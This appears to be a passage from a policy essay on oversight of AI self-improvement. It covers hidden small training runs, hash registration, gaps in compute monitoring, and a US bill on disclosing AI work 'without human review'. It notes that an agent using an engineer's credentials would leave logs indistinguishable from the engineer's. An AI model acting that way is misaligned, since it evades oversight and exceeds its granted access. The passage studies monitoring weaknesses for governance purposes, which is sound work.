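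Small runs can also share hardware with ordinary use. Twenty minutes is 0.2% of a week, and Eyuboglu and colleagues suggest training caches at night, when computers would otherwise be idle. About 40% of the operations in the coding agent's run are inference anyway, because the student has to write its answers and the teacher has to read them. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), monitoring can currently tell training from inference by their patterns of computation, but this may become harder as the two converge. In test-time training, for example, the model trains whenever it reads. Some hardware may not be monitored at all. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international agreements, does not cover consumer graphics cards, which might be enough to train a cache for a small model.

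### What records could prove

A company that wants to show it has followed the rules can register the cryptographic hash of each version, and an inspector can compare it with the hash of the weights in use. If the hashes differ, the agent is not running the registered version. The agent could still be using an unregistered adapter or trained cache even if they match, so the company would have to register those files as well. Test-time training would change the weights in memory during every session, so the inspector could check only that each session began from the registered file and that nobody had saved the changed weights.

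An inspector can use a hash to tell that the weights have changed, but needs the company's record of how it made the version to establish what changed them. The run is small enough to hide easily, but checking it also takes little computation. An inspector could repeat the less demanding form of the run in about ten minutes on 16 chips and compare the results. Rounding differences between chips can prevent an exact match, so either the company would have to fix the order of the calculations or the inspector would have to accept a close match.

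It is harder to prove what data went into a model without repeating the training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that developers log their training data for review, but adds that methods for proving which data trained a model are not yet ready for use.

Even a complete list of jobs would not show whether each one was allowed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses how an operator can prove that it ran no undeclared jobs, but sets aside whether the declared jobs comply with the rules. An entry for "weekly distillation" could refer to the payroll agent or to an agent that designs training methods. Logs are also weak evidence of who started a run, because an agent using an engineer's credentials would leave the same entry as the engineer. Checking which credentials the agent can reach would be more useful.

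The best evidence of small hidden training runs may come from people, because an employee is more likely than a power meter to reveal a 20-minute run. *Article X* of the online treaty describes individuals who report dangerous AI activities as a key source of information and provides protections for them. *Article IX* would place auditors inside selected high-risk organisations.

### Estimates of work without human review

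The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) would rely on developers' own figures. Developers of frontier models can make agreements with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, to have their models evaluated before deployment. Under the act, NIST could sign such an agreement only if the developer promised to disclose, on request, how much AI had helped to build the model. NIST could ask for any measure of this that the company already keeps, an estimate of how much of the AI's work took place "without human review", and the method behind the estimate. Each evaluation would also have to test how well the model can do AI research by itself.

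The same work can produce very different estimates depending on the method. Suppose an engineer reads all of the coding agent's new notes and 1% of the practice answers. The share of work without human review is zero if the company counts notes and 99% if it counts practice answers. If it counts the teacher's probabilities, the share is practically 100%. The bill does not specify which measure to use or how careful a review has to be.

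Developers could also avoid the questions. The Office of Rep. Pat Harrigan's *Congressman Pat Harrigan Co-Leads Bipartisan Bill to Track Self-Improving AI* (2026) says participation would remain voluntary and the bill creates no new mandates, so a developer that signed no agreement would not have to disclose anything. A model that stayed inside the company might never be evaluated, and Whitesides points out that the labs' most advanced systems are not always the ones the public sees. The bill went to the House science committee in August 2026, according to ourcongress.app's *H.R. 10180* (2026), and it will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress does not pass it.

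Other proposals would make reporting compulsory. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. In California, Becker's bill would require leading developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide computing power between safety work and building more capable models, and independent evaluators would verify the reports, according to Focal News. Context distillation would hardly show up in these computing figures, because training the successor on notes from 500 agents would take about as much computation as 100,000 H100s can do in under a minute. A report that listed each new version and the source of its training data would reveal much more.

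### If learning moves into text

Restricting weight updates might only move agents' learning elsewhere. Companies would still want agents that improve with experience, so they could put more of the learning into notes or into scaffolding, which is the software that controls what a model reads, which tools it can use and in what order it works. A rule that applied only to weights would not have covered SICA, a coding agent that raised its score on a set of software tasks from 17% to 53% by rewriting its own scaffolding, without any change to its weights.

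But text and scaffolding may be safer places for an agent to learn than its weights, because people can easily read and undo changes to notes or code. Even if the agent learned just as much, it would be easier to supervise. On this view, moving learning out of the weights is a reason to adopt the rule.

The argument works only if the learning moves into something people can read. If a law covers only the model's own weights, companies have a strong incentive to use trained caches, which take much less memory than keeping the text in context but which nobody can read. Lawmakers who want agents to learn in text would therefore have to restrict caches and adapters too, and expect pressure for exceptions because long contexts are expensive to run.

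Readable notes can still be too long for anyone to read. The lab's 500 research agents would write about 5.5 million words of notes a week, some describing experiments that few people understand. The lab could also use the notes to build better models without distilling the notes themselves. A limit on gains should therefore apply to the whole agent, and evaluators should test the agent with the notes and scaffolding it uses at work.
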